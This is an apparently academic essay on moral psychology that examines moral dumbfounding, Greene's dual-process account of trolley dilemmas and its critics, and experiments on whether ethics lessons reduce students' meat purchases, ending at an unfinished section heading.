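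An intuitionist can reverse the explanation, since people who felt little revulsion may have found it easier to believe the happy ending. Haidt similarly suggests that a gut feeling against abortion may lead people to believe that life begins at conception. Royzman and colleagues found that doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted condemnation better than nausea and other signs of physical disgust did. But they accept that some people probably inferred that the act was harmful because they already thought it was wrong.

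People can believe the story and still condemn the siblings for the risk they took. In an online experiment, 238 Americans read a milder version in which Julie and Mark are first cousins. The more likely they thought it was that the sex could have caused harm, the more wrong they judged it, with a correlation of 0.64. In a second sample, however, disgust rose with both perceived risk and wrongness, so the correlations can't show which of the three came first.

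A later experiment therefore had some people read three ways in which the night could have gone badly, such as failed contraception or the family finding out. Others read three neutral changes, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. The people who had read about dangers rated the act 5.04 out of 7 for wrongness, against 4.57 for the others. Thinking about risk increased condemnation, but only by about half a point. The rest of the disapproval might come from risks that people had already thought of, or from something else. A defender of Haidt could add that a list of dangers is the kind of argument that gives a listener a new intuition.

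### Agreeing with a reason and judging by it

Suppose a man turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend says a surfing competition will have filled the beach anyway, and he replies, "Yeah, exactly!" The crowds are a good reason to stay at home, but they aren't why he decided to. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues use this example to argue that students who agreed with a principle about harm or norms had not necessarily based their judgement on it.

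They ran three online studies with 723 people in total. Participants read the Julie and Mark story, gave a reason in their own words, and then read rebuttals of the usual arguments. Finally, they chose between saying that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a reason. The table shows how many chose to condemn the act without a reason, under different rules for excluding people who might have had one.

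| Who is left in the count | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Without those who endorsed a principle (Royzman's rule) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Without those who endorsed a principle and had also stated it themselves | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| As above, but a harm principle counts only if applied consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

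Royzman's rule clearly excludes too many people. In the largest study, it removed 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, because it counted them as having a reason to condemn it.

The other rules probably exclude too few people, because someone can have a reason and not think to type it into a box. The test of consistency is weaker still. To pass it, people had to object to boxing, contact sports and any activity that might harm those taking part. Only one of the 111 people in the second study did so while also endorsing and stating the harm principle. Hardly anybody believes that all risky activities are wrong. A person can accept boxing, where both fighters know the dangers and have trained for them, and still think that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that narrower principles about harm may guide people's judgements.

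Across the three studies, about 18 per cent of people condemned the siblings and admitted they could not think of a reason, while 57 per cent said they had one. Some of the 18 per cent may have ticked the easiest box to get through the questionnaire. Still, the figure was almost the same in each study, and even Royzman's rule left 9 such people among 84 in the largest. Dumbfounding seems to be real, but only a minority of people show it, far fewer than the original interviews suggested.

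Moral dumbfounding also occurs outside Western student samples and in response to acts that aren't disgusting. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of online lecture notes, describes a 2023 study that found it in China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. Chinese participants were dumbfounded most often by the cannibalism story. The Indian and Middle Eastern samples were dumbfounded most often by a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, which is hard to explain by revulsion.

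The rebuttals changed few verdicts. In the largest study, 75.5 per cent of people judged the siblings' behaviour wrong at the start and 71.1 per cent at the end. Haidt takes this sort of persistence as a sign that the judgements never rested on the reasons people gave. He may often be right, but keeping a belief after losing an argument can be sensible. Someone who can't find the mistake in a clever proof that 1 equals 2 should still believe that they are different numbers.

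### Quick, explained afterwards, or inborn

Discussions of the story often fail to distinguish the claims that moral judgement is quick, that people find their reasons afterwards, and that the intuition is inborn. There is good evidence that moral judgement is quick, but the evidence that reasons come afterwards is mixed and depends partly on what "afterwards" means. Even if both claims were true of every moral judgement, the intuitions might all be learned, as a chess master learns to see the right move quickly.

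To return to drunk driving, most people feel at once that it is wrong for a friend to pick up the car keys after five beers. If the friend got home safely and an interviewer kept insisting that nobody was hurt, some of them would probably struggle to explain why it was wrong, much as the students did. But nobody is born believing that drunk driving is wrong. People learned it, partly from reasons such as what alcohol does to a driver's reactions and how many people drunk drivers kill, and they no longer need to go through those reasons each time.

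Paul Bloom, who later worked on the 2007 puppet experiment with infants, and David Pizarro replied to Haidt in 2003 that intuitions can store the results of earlier reasoning, much as practice lets an adult see that seven eights are 56 without counting. If so, a reason that someone gives after a judgement may have helped to form the intuition years earlier. The reason would then not be a rationalisation, but an interviewer who heard it only after the verdict couldn't tell the difference.

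The reply has limits, because few people have worked out for themselves what is wrong with incest. Most were probably told that it is wrong, or noticed that nobody did it. If their intuition stores any reasoning, it may be other people's. Cofnas suggests that communities banned incest because they saw that it produced sickly children. If so, the stammering student's intuition rests on a sound observation. But people can inherit bad reasoning in the same way, so an intuition that stores reasoning may still be wrong. A quick contempt for some minority, for example, may also go back to arguments that somebody once found convincing.

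Haidt thinks moral intuitions are partly inborn, but he argues for this separately. He compares human norms with those of chimpanzees, and he cites the anthropologist Alan Fiske's observation that children care little about fairness until about age four, however often their parents tell them to share. They then start to insist on it, even when nobody has encouraged them. Such a sudden change looks more like maturation than gradual teaching, though it might also happen when children become able to count and compare shares.

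Much of the other evidence in the same paper shows how learning produces intuitions. A Hindu girl who practises bowing comes to do it automatically. In the same way, children in Orissa, in eastern India, who grow up with rules about where to take off their shoes and who may enter a temple come to *feel* that purity and pollution must be kept apart. An American visitor can learn the same rules without feeling this. In a study of Japanese children who had lived in California for a few years, those who were there between the ages of 9 and 15 came to react to problems with friends as Americans do. Those who arrived later could state the American norms but never came to find them natural. Haidt also cites evidence that the brain learns social skills partly through the circuits it uses to learn movements, so these skills become fast and automatic with practice.

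He concludes that intuitions are "both innate and enculturated", which may well be true. But people would probably respond to Julie and Mark the same way even if the aversion to sibling incest were entirely taught, so evidence that it is inborn has to come from elsewhere, such as the Taiwanese marriages.

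## Trolley problems: whether duty-based ethics rationalises emotion

The psychologist Joshua Greene argues in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) that many moral philosophers, like the students who condemned Julie and Mark, look for reasons to justify their emotional reactions, though with more time and skill. He thinks deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever good would result, is largely a defence of such reactions, and that utilitarianism is not. His main evidence comes from trolley problems, imaginary cases that philosophers have argued about since Philippa Foot introduced the first one in 1967.

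In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think throwing the switch is acceptable. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people in most studies think pushing the stranger is wrong, although it also kills one person to save five.

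One explanation is that it is wrong to use a person as a means. The five would be just as safe if the man on the side track vanished, whereas pushing the stranger off the bridge saves them only because his body stops the trolley. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tested this idea with the loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five and the trolley would still kill them if the man on the loop didn't stop it. Turning the trolley now uses him just as pushing would use the stranger, yet most people accept it. Other principles have run into similar counterexamples, and some philosophers have stopped looking for one that explains these judgements.

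### Greene's dual-process theory

Greene asked what causes the two reactions, not what would justify them. In his dual-process theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a fast, automatic emotion, which he likens to an alarm. The thought of throwing a switch sets off little or none, so people are free to weigh five deaths against one. He classifies verdicts by their content, so refusing to push despite the benefits is "characteristically deontological", even if the person has never heard of Kant, and choosing to save more lives is characteristically utilitarian.

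In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of nine people as they considered 53 short problems, then ran a similar experiment with nine others. They called a moral problem personal if the act would probably do serious bodily harm to particular people and did more than redirect an existing threat. Personal problems produced more activity in brain regions linked to emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in regions linked to reasoning and working memory. A larger study in 2004 included a harder case, in which a parent hiding from soldiers with other villagers must smother a crying baby or let the soldiers find and kill everyone. In cases like this, the reasoning regions were more active when people approved of the killing than when they rejected it.

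Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, accepts that these results suggest something like the dual-process theory, but finds the rest of the early evidence weaker. One region linked to emotion, the posterior cingulate, was also more active when people gave utilitarian answers to personal problems. The response times were a bigger problem. If people have to override an emotional reaction to approve of pushing, approval should take longer than refusal. Greene's team reported this pattern in 2001, with approval taking 6.8 seconds and refusal 5.0.

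This comparison pooled answers to very different problems. Some were hardly dilemmas, such as whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Suppose ten people judge the footbridge case, five approve, and everyone takes 7 seconds. All ten then reject killing the boss in 4 seconds. Approvals average 7 seconds and refusals average 5, even though approving in the footbridge case took no longer than refusing. When Greene's team left out problems like the boss one, they found no reliable difference. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data and concluded that the data contradicted the prediction.

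Mental load should also make a difference, because a distracting task uses up the capacity for reasoning. In 2008 Greene's team found that such a task slowed utilitarian but not deontological answers to difficult personal problems. However, it did not make utilitarian answers less common. Greene's team suggested that participants had pushed through the distraction, but to do that, participants would have had to know in advance which answer they wanted to reach. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), with 1,413 participants in Sweden, Austria and the United States, found that neither time pressure nor mental load changed people's verdicts.

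The best evidence for emotion's role now comes from comparing people who differ in how much emotion they bring to the decision. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, cite people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region needed for bringing emotion into decisions. These patients approve of pushing the stranger more often than other people do. So do people with a disorder that detaches them from their emotions, and people reading the problem in a foreign language, which seems to dampen feeling. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, who describe their decisions as more emotional, mostly approve less often. One early study of prefrontal patients is hard to interpret because the damage also reached a region linked to reasoning. Still, there is good evidence that emotion contributes to refusing to push, and much less evidence that utilitarian answers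 need slow reasoning.

### The same order in every country

If the alarm is part of human nature, people everywhere should mind the push more than the switch. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to three cases from 70,000 website visitors, collected in ten languages. The table gives the average of the countries' approval rates.

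| Case | Does saving the five require the man's death? | Does anyone use force on him? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Yes | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the levels varied a good deal, and people in China and Japan approved much less often than Americans. Approval was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with a correlation of 0.67 for the switch. Awad and colleagues suggest that approving of a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. The 51 per cent figure for the footbridge is high compared with other studies, perhaps because of who visits such websites. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who described themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32.

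Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries to study the effect of personal force, meaning killing with one's own muscles. In the Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries, people rated a sacrifice as less acceptable when it needed personal force, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points on a nine-point scale in the trolley version. The main analysis excluded 80.6 per cent of participants, many of them because they already knew about trolley problems, but the effect remained when the team included them. In Western countries, force also mattered more when the death was the means of saving the others. The evidence for that pattern was mixed in Southern countries and inconclusive in Eastern ones.

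Few researchers have tested these problems outside industrial societies. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reports that people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined towards utilitarian answers than Canadians were, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance of such answers among horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

Awad and colleagues think a pattern found everywhere should be explained by basic mental processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this inference. Every society has to stop its members from pushing each other to their deaths, but none needed a rule about railway switches until recently. For that reason alone, children everywhere could learn a stronger aversion to pushing someone than to using a switch.

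### The argument against deontology

Greene uses these findings against deontology, and so does Peter Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*. Singer is a utilitarian philosopher. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For most of their history, humans and their ancestors could hurt each other only at close range, so they evolved an immediate aversion to doing so.
2. This aversion produces the judgement that pushing the stranger is wrong, and similar emotions produce other deontological judgements. Utilitarian judgements come from reasoning.
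3. Deontological theories mostly agree with these emotions, and the best explanation is that philosophers devised the theories to justify what they already felt.
4. It makes no moral difference whether a killing happens at close range.
5. Deontological intuitions therefore give no support to the theories that rest on them, whereas utilitarian judgements keep their force.

Greene illustrates the third step with an imaginary friend, Alice, who gives thoughtful reasons for liking or disliking each person she dates, such as that one is witty or another is self-absorbed. Then you notice that she has liked everybody over six foot four and nobody under it. You can tell without examining her reasons that she is rationalising. Greene thinks emotion predicts deontologists' verdicts in the same way that height predicts Alice's.

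Punishment is one of Greene's better examples. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people about fining a company whose flu vaccine had killed a child. In one version, the fine would lead the company to make a safer vaccine. In another, the company would stop making the vaccine, which did more good than harm and nobody else could produce. Most people thought the fine should be the same in both. Kant's theory of punishment supports their judgment, since it holds that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not any good comes of it. Greene argues that anger at cheats evolved because it protected cooperation, and that natural selection gave people a direct desire to punish, just as it gave them hunger rather than an interest in nutrition. On his account, the desire persists even when punishment does no good, and the theory that wrongdoers deserve to suffer rationalises it.

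### Where the alarm comes from

Greene's later work weakens the claim that people inherit the aversion. Caviola and Greene describe it as a mental habit of attaching feelings to kinds of action based on their past consequences. A child who shoves others sees them cry and gets into trouble, and eventually the thought of shoving feels bad. Evolution presumably made this kind of learning possible, but a learned habit is not an inherited response to ancient violence. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether a killing uses a method that was possible a million years ago. This argument is much weaker if people learned the aversion as children.

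### Whether the cases test the theories

Berker's main objection to the second step is that the problems used in the scanner did not properly separate deontology from utilitarianism. Deontologists also forbid lying and breaking promises, which involve no violence, so alarm at violence could explain only part of what they believe. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify Greene's problems, most saw a choice between a deontological and a utilitarian option in only 5 of 19 personal problems and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. In a case devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm, known as the lazy Susan, five people are sitting on a huge turntable in the trolley's path, and pushing it swings them to safety but crushes a bystander. The case is personal by Greene's definition, but Kamm gives the utilitarian answer that pushing is permissible. Greene has accepted that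 his definition was wrong.

Greene defends the labels by comparing deontology to water. Islanders who define water as a liquid would wrongly deny that ice is water. Philosophers who define deontology as a theory of rights and duties may likewise be mistaken, if it is really a pattern of emotional judgement. Berker compares this to saying that the name of a mathematical conjecture really refers to digestion. Greene can study the pattern of judgement, but showing that emotion drives it doesn't show what drives Kant's theory.

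The utilitarian side has the same problem. Kahane and colleagues built a scale that scores willingness to harm separately from equal concern for everybody, and they argue that sacrificial dilemmas measure only willingness to harm. Someone may approve of pushing the stranger because they care about the five or, as people with psychopathic traits probably do, because they care little about the stranger. Equal concern is the core of utilitarianism, and acting on it is expensive. Kahane and colleagues note that the median British donor gives £168 a year to charity, while people in the effective altruism movement often pledge a tenth of their income, which would be about £2,700 on a typical salary. Willingness to push a stranger off a bridge is very weak evidence of whether someone would give that much.

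In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested whether people reach utilitarian answers by correcting an intuition. They asked people for a first answer under a tight deadline while remembering a pattern, then let them think for as long as they liked. Most of those who finished with the utilitarian answer had already given it at the start. Defenders of the dual-process theory can reply that comparing five with one takes hardly any time. That may be true, but then both responses are quick, so the utilitarian one no longer looks like the product of reflection, and speed can't count against only one of them.

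### Agreement between feelings and theories

People's emotions may match a moral theory because both are responses to the same thing. A father's horror at seeing his child near a cliff matches a sound argument about the danger of falling, but the argument is not a rationalisation of the horror. In the same way, people may be horrified by pushing the man off the footbridge partly because it uses him as an object, which is what a Kantian says is wrong with it. Alice's case is different because she responds to her dates' height but explains her preference by their wit, which has nothing to do with height.

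Greene's reply to this is the most serious part of his case. If emotions evolved because they helped people cooperate, he says, a deontologist has to explain how they also came to match a moral truth that does not depend on emotion. Kant could have said that God arranged it, but a modern deontologist who thinks reason alone discovers the truth has no such explanation ready.

Greene's argument is weakest on Kant's claim that one must not lie even to a murderer who is looking for one's friend. No common emotion would lead someone to tell the truth there, so Kant must have followed his theory. Greene treats this as an exception and points out that today's Kantians try to explain it away. They probably do so because the verdict feels wrong, which supports Greene's view of today's Kantians. But a theory that can lead its inventor to a conclusion he did not want does more than rationalise his emotions.

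### Hands, trapdoors and moral relevance

Berker accepts the fourth step, and thinks every reasonable philosopher would agree that harming someone with bare hands is no worse than harming them from a distance. He questions whether distance is what people respond to. Greene had described the relevant kind of harm in two ways, as harm "up close and personal" and as harm that starts a new threat to somebody. Berker objects that Greene sorts the cases by whether the harm starts a new threat, but dismisses people's verdicts as responses to closeness. It sounds absurd to care about closeness, but it doesn't sound absurd to care whether one creates a threat or merely redirects one.

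Caviola and Greene report that 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man off the bridge by hand, while 59 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by throwing a switch. Both plans use his body to stop the trolley and start a new threat to him, so no defensible principle seems to separate them. About four fifths of people usually approve of the ordinary switch case, so the use of muscle power may account for somewhat more than half of the gap between that case and the push. The remainder, about 20 points, fits the old distinction between killing as a means and killing as a side effect, which a deontologist can defend. The calculation is rough because it compares different groups of people. Berker also notes that in this research, people who doubted that the plan would save the five were more likely to condemn it, so some were judging a riskier plan than the one described.

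The brain scans add nothing to this part of the argument. As Berker points out, the claim that deontological judgements respond to irrelevant factors would be just as strong or weak without any mention of emotion. Roskies (2018) says all parties now agree that the neuroscience does not lead directly to an ethical conclusion. Greene relies on the premise that the factors are irrelevant, which he thinks is self-evident and others dispute. But Berker's conclusion that science can only provide hints seems too strong. Nobody could have learned by reflection alone that a trapdoor changes people's verdict, and a deontologist who knows this has a reason to trust the reaction to the footbridge case less.

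### Whether utilitarianism escapes

Singer expects the objection that utilitarians also depend on an intuition, that five deaths are worse than one. He replies that this intuition is rational and not a product of evolution. He links it to a principle of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Evolution is unlikely to have produced such a principle, since it favours concern for relatives and partners.

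The reply works better for part of utilitarianism than for the whole. A mother who would sooner lose one child than five has an obvious evolutionary advantage, so evolution can explain the preference for saving more lives without appeal to pure reason. Equal concern for strangers is harder to explain this way. But Berker objects that Singer offers a false choice between judgements with an evolutionary or cultural history and judgements with a rational basis, because every human belief, including those in mathematics, has some history. Singer traces common attitudes to abortion and suicide to nearly two thousand years of Christianity, and one could say much the same about the idea that every person counts equally.

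A deontologist can also use the fourth step against utilitarianism. Greene says deontological judgement responds to something irrelevant, but the deontologist can reply that utilitarian judgement ignores something relevant, such as the fact that the stranger has only one life and gets nothing in return for losing it. Each side then appeals to its own sense of what matters, as it did before the brain-imaging studies. Some philosophers argue that evolution undermines all moral belief, which would count against Singer's utilitarianism as much as Kant's ethics.

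Caviola and Greene offer a modest defence. People who see through trick questions are also more likely to give utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas. In a typical trick question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the person has to say what the ball costs. The quick answer is ten cents, but the right answer is five. They say this does not make utilitarianism the better theory. It may show only that people who enjoy puzzles treat the trolley problem as a puzzle.

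### An unconscious moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail agrees with Greene that people can't see how they reach their verdicts, but he thinks they do it by following unconscious rules. He draws on Noam Chomsky's account of language. English speakers know at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, though few could state the rule it breaks. Chomsky inferred that they have an unconscious grammar, part of it inborn. Mikhail proposes a moral grammar of the same kind.

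On this account, people first analyse an act unconsciously. They put its parts in time order, work out what causes what, and separate the agent's goal and means from the side effects. They then apply rules such as a ban on deliberately striking someone without consent. An exception, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, allows a harm that is only a side effect if the good outweighs it and there is no better way. In the footbridge case, the trolley hits the man first, and this saves the five, so the harm is a means and the ban applies. In the switch case, turning the trolley saves the five, and the trolley hits the man as a side effect, so the exception applies. Any emotion comes after this analysis, since people need to understand what happened before they can be horrified by it.

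Thomas Aquinas wrote about double effect in the thirteenth century, and modern laws of war use the idea to distinguish bombing civilians from bombing a weapons factory near them. If Mikhail is right, Aquinas was like a grammarian who writes down a rule that speakers already follow. His principle would describe what produces the judgement rather than rationalise it. That wouldn't justify the principle, though. A rule of English grammar is correct because English speakers follow it, but a moral rule could be wrong even if it were inborn and universal.

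The loop case is a fair test because the man's death is the means of saving the others, so a strict rule against using people that way would condemn turning the trolley as firmly as pushing him. In Awad and colleagues' data, approval fell only from 81 per cent in the switch case to 72 per cent in the loop case. Mikhail can reply that people find it hard to tell whether the death on the loop is intended, and the small drop appeared in every country, which suggests that they notice something. The trapdoor case is harder for him to explain, because pushing the man and dropping him through a trapdoor both use him as a means and both subject him to a blow he hasn't consented to. A grammar that gives different verdicts on them needs a further rule about muscular force, which looks much more like Greene's alarm.

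The evidence that the rules are inborn is weak. Mikhail argues that people apply distinctions that nobody taught them and that they can't state, but children could learn these distinctions by hearing adults excuse accidents and blame deliberate harm. Awad and colleagues note that the weight people give to intention varies across cultures and disappears in some small-scale societies, which would be odd if everyone inherited a system for computing it. Both men are probably partly right. People seem to analyse an act for means and side effects and also to recoil from physical violence, and neither response has been shown to be independent of upbringing.

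### How the order of cases changes principles

Greene infers that philosophers fit their principles to their reactions. In a study published in 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave more than 300 professional philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public, a series of moral cases in varying order, including versions of the switch and the footbridge. People who read about the push first were more likely to rate the two acts as equally bad, mainly because they judged the switch more harshly. The order influenced the philosophers as much as everyone else.

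Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked participants whether they accepted certain general principles, including the one behind double effect, that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. The philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order in which they had read the cases. Those who had just condemned the push probably felt bound to be strict about the switch as well, and then saw less need for a principle that separates the two cases. Those who began with the switch probably reached two different verdicts, which double effect could reconcile.

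This is better evidence about how people build moral systems than the brain scans are, because the order of the cases changed whether people endorsed the principle itself. No philosopher would offer that order as a reason to accept a principle. A principle that somebody has defended against critics for twenty years ought to be steadier than one endorsed in a survey. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The effect of order on their verdicts was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on the problem or said they already had a settled opinion.

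The finding isn't specific to deontology, because the order of the cases can lead philosophers either to accept double effect or to reject it, and rejecting it moves them towards utilitarianism. It does count against a common method in ethics, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Philosophers start with considered judgements about cases, look for principles that fit them, and adjust both until they agree. Singer objects that this treats intuitions as data, when they may only reflect what people evolved or learned to feel. A follower of Rawls can answer that the method lets philosophers discard unreliable judgements. But they would first have to know which of their judgements are unreliable, and in the second study, philosophers who thought their opinions were settled were as easily swayed as the rest.

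## The ethics of eating meat: when argument changes conduct

Singer, who objects to treating intuitions as data, is best known for arguing that an animal's suffering matters as much as a similar amount of human suffering. Most people find this unintuitive, and kin selection and reciprocity give them little reason to care that much about a pig. If arguments for such a view change what people do, moral reasoning does more than defend what they already felt.

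Some people say that an argument led them to stop eating meat. The primatologist Jane Goodall says she became a vegetarian after reading Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). But people can be wrong about why they changed, and they often misreport what they eat. A better test is to give the argument to some people and not to others, then compare what they buy.

### Two lessons and 13,642 receipts

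*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a test of this kind at the University of California, Riverside. Beforehand, Singer and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after studying the argument, while Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference. Singer had seen some of his own students become vegetarian or vegan, as he wrote in a column for The Jordan Times.

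The analysis covered 1,143 students in four large introductory philosophy courses. For one week in 2017, some discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied the ethics of charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The charity groups had a similar lesson based on an article in which Singer argues that people should give to effective charities instead of buying luxuries.

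Rachels argues that modern meat production makes animals suffer greatly, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to cause this suffering. His argument assumes much less than Singer's principle does. Somebody who thinks a pig's pain counts for a tenth as much as a person's could still think it outweighs the pleasure of eating bacon. The lesson therefore began with a belief most people already hold, that it is wrong to cause suffering for a trivial reason, and led to a conclusion that most of them resist.

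Schwitzgebel and his co-authors obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases that 495 of the students made before and after the lesson. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity groups. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week after the lesson, 43 per cent of respondents from the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent from the charity groups.

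Only one student clearly switched to a vegetarian diet, so the drop in meat purchases came mostly from many students buying a little less. The drop showed no sign of fading, but most students' records ended within a couple of months. Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimate that the effect lasted at least several weeks.

Assignment to groups in the experiment was not fully random, and all the assistants who taught the meat lesson were vegetarians. The assistant seems to have mattered, since agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent among one assistant's students to 59 per cent among another's. The statistical models did not account for this, so the result is less certain than it looks. The researchers also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10 per cent of those who used them chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. But the margin of error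 was about six percentage points either way, nearly as large as the effect in the receipts, so the vouchers are weak evidence for or against an effect.

### The film and the teacher

The first experiment could not show whether the film or the vegetarian teachers had produced the effect, so Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer changed both in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). In autumn 2019, 730 students in three courses studied Rachels's article. About half of them watched the film in class, and most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and tests in advance. They had receipts for only 113 of the students, whom they compared with 226 students not taking the courses.

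The table shows the percentage of purchases that contained meat, before and after the lesson, in both experiments.

| Group | $4.99 or more: before | $4.99 or more: after | All purchases: before | All purchases: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat lesson | 51.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 24.8 |
| 2017, charity lesson | 51.6 | 51.9 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| 2019, meat lesson with film | 51.4 | 36.7 | 29.6 | 20.9 |
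| 2019, meat lesson without film | 50.0 | 46.8 | 29.8 | 25.1 |
| 2019, no lesson | 52.0 | 53.0 | 30.7 | 30.4 |

The lesson seems to have worked without the film, but the evidence is weak. The fall in meat buying was barely significant across all purchases (*p* = 0.047) and not significant among larger ones. Opinions changed just as much without the film as with it. Across both groups, the share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. The assistants' own diets made little difference to what students bought. Meat purchases fell from 30 to 23 per cent among students of vegetarians, and from 28 to 23 per cent among students of meat-eaters.

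### How often persuasion works

A lecture on climate change and health may have a longer effect. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, report that meat consumption was 5.6 percentage points lower among students who heard one, and that the difference lasted three years. But Schwitzgebel and his co-authors say that in an earlier paper by Jalil's team, meat purchases returned to roughly their old level within a year, so it is unclear how long such effects last. The lecture also appealed partly to students' interest in their own health, which makes it a poor test of moral argument.

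*Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports two small experiments in Britain. In Edinburgh, 73 per cent of people who had watched a film about farming and the environment used a free voucher on a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29 per cent of those who had watched one about renewable energy. Only 39 people took part. In Cambridge, 102 students chose a meal for a formal dinner after watching a film about the environment, the ethics of animal farming, or renewable energy. The ethics film on its own had no statistically significant effect. The organisation that made the farming films also paid for the research.

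Other attempts to reduce meat eating have mostly had small effects. Green, Smith and Mathur (2024), in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, pooled 41 of the more rigorous randomised studies, most of which tried to persuade people with arguments. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, even the first Riverside result, the fall in the 2017 meat groups, was about twice that, at 0.14. Studies that narrowly missed the criteria for rigour had larger effects, at 0.2. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praised the team's openness but criticised how it handled missing data and how much it guessed when coding effect sizes. The exact average is therefore doubtful, but better methods would probably not make it large. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption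 of meat* found that a film made people intend to eat less meat but did not change what they ate.

The Riverside result may therefore depend on the audience. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose meat partly because they thought Californian students' opinions on it were unsettled. The charity lesson had no such success. Students who had read Singer's case against luxuries were slightly *less* likely than the meat groups to say they would avoid spending large sums on them. Arguments can change conduct, but they seem to do so only in people who are already close to changing.

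### Why ethicists behave like their colleagues

If moral argument generally improved conduct, people who study it for a living should behave better than others. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other professors on many measures, including giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers, stealing library books and joining the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. Ethicists did no better. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating it about as often. Because of these findings, Schwitzgebel had expected the students' lesson to fail.

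The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that professors may be settled in their ways because philosophy already changed them as students. This doesn't explain the result very well, since philosophers who gave up meat at twenty should still eat less of it at fifty than chemists who never studied the question. Schwitzgebel's explanation is that people mostly behave like those around them. An ethicist's colleagues go on eating meat whatever the ethicist concludes, but a student who sees classmates take vegetarianism seriously may start to think it normal.

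That explanation fits the students' data, but it attributes much of the effect to social influence and less to argument. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors write that the lesson could have worked through argument and facts, through emotion, or through the example of other people. Their experiment could not show which of these influenced the students.

The evidence for social influence is suggestive. At the end of the 2019 lesson, assistants invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, then left the room. Overall, 39 per cent pledged, but the figure ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

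Beliefs also predicted purchases poorly. In 2017, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying less meat was 0.13, which accounts for under 2 per cent of the variation between students. We would expect a stronger link if the lesson had worked mainly by convincing students that eating meat is wrong. However, the questionnaire measured belief only roughly, and campus receipts record only part of a student's diet. The result is also compatible with Haidt's model, in which someone else's argument can change a judgement by producing a new intuition.

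### Thinking by a subject's own standards

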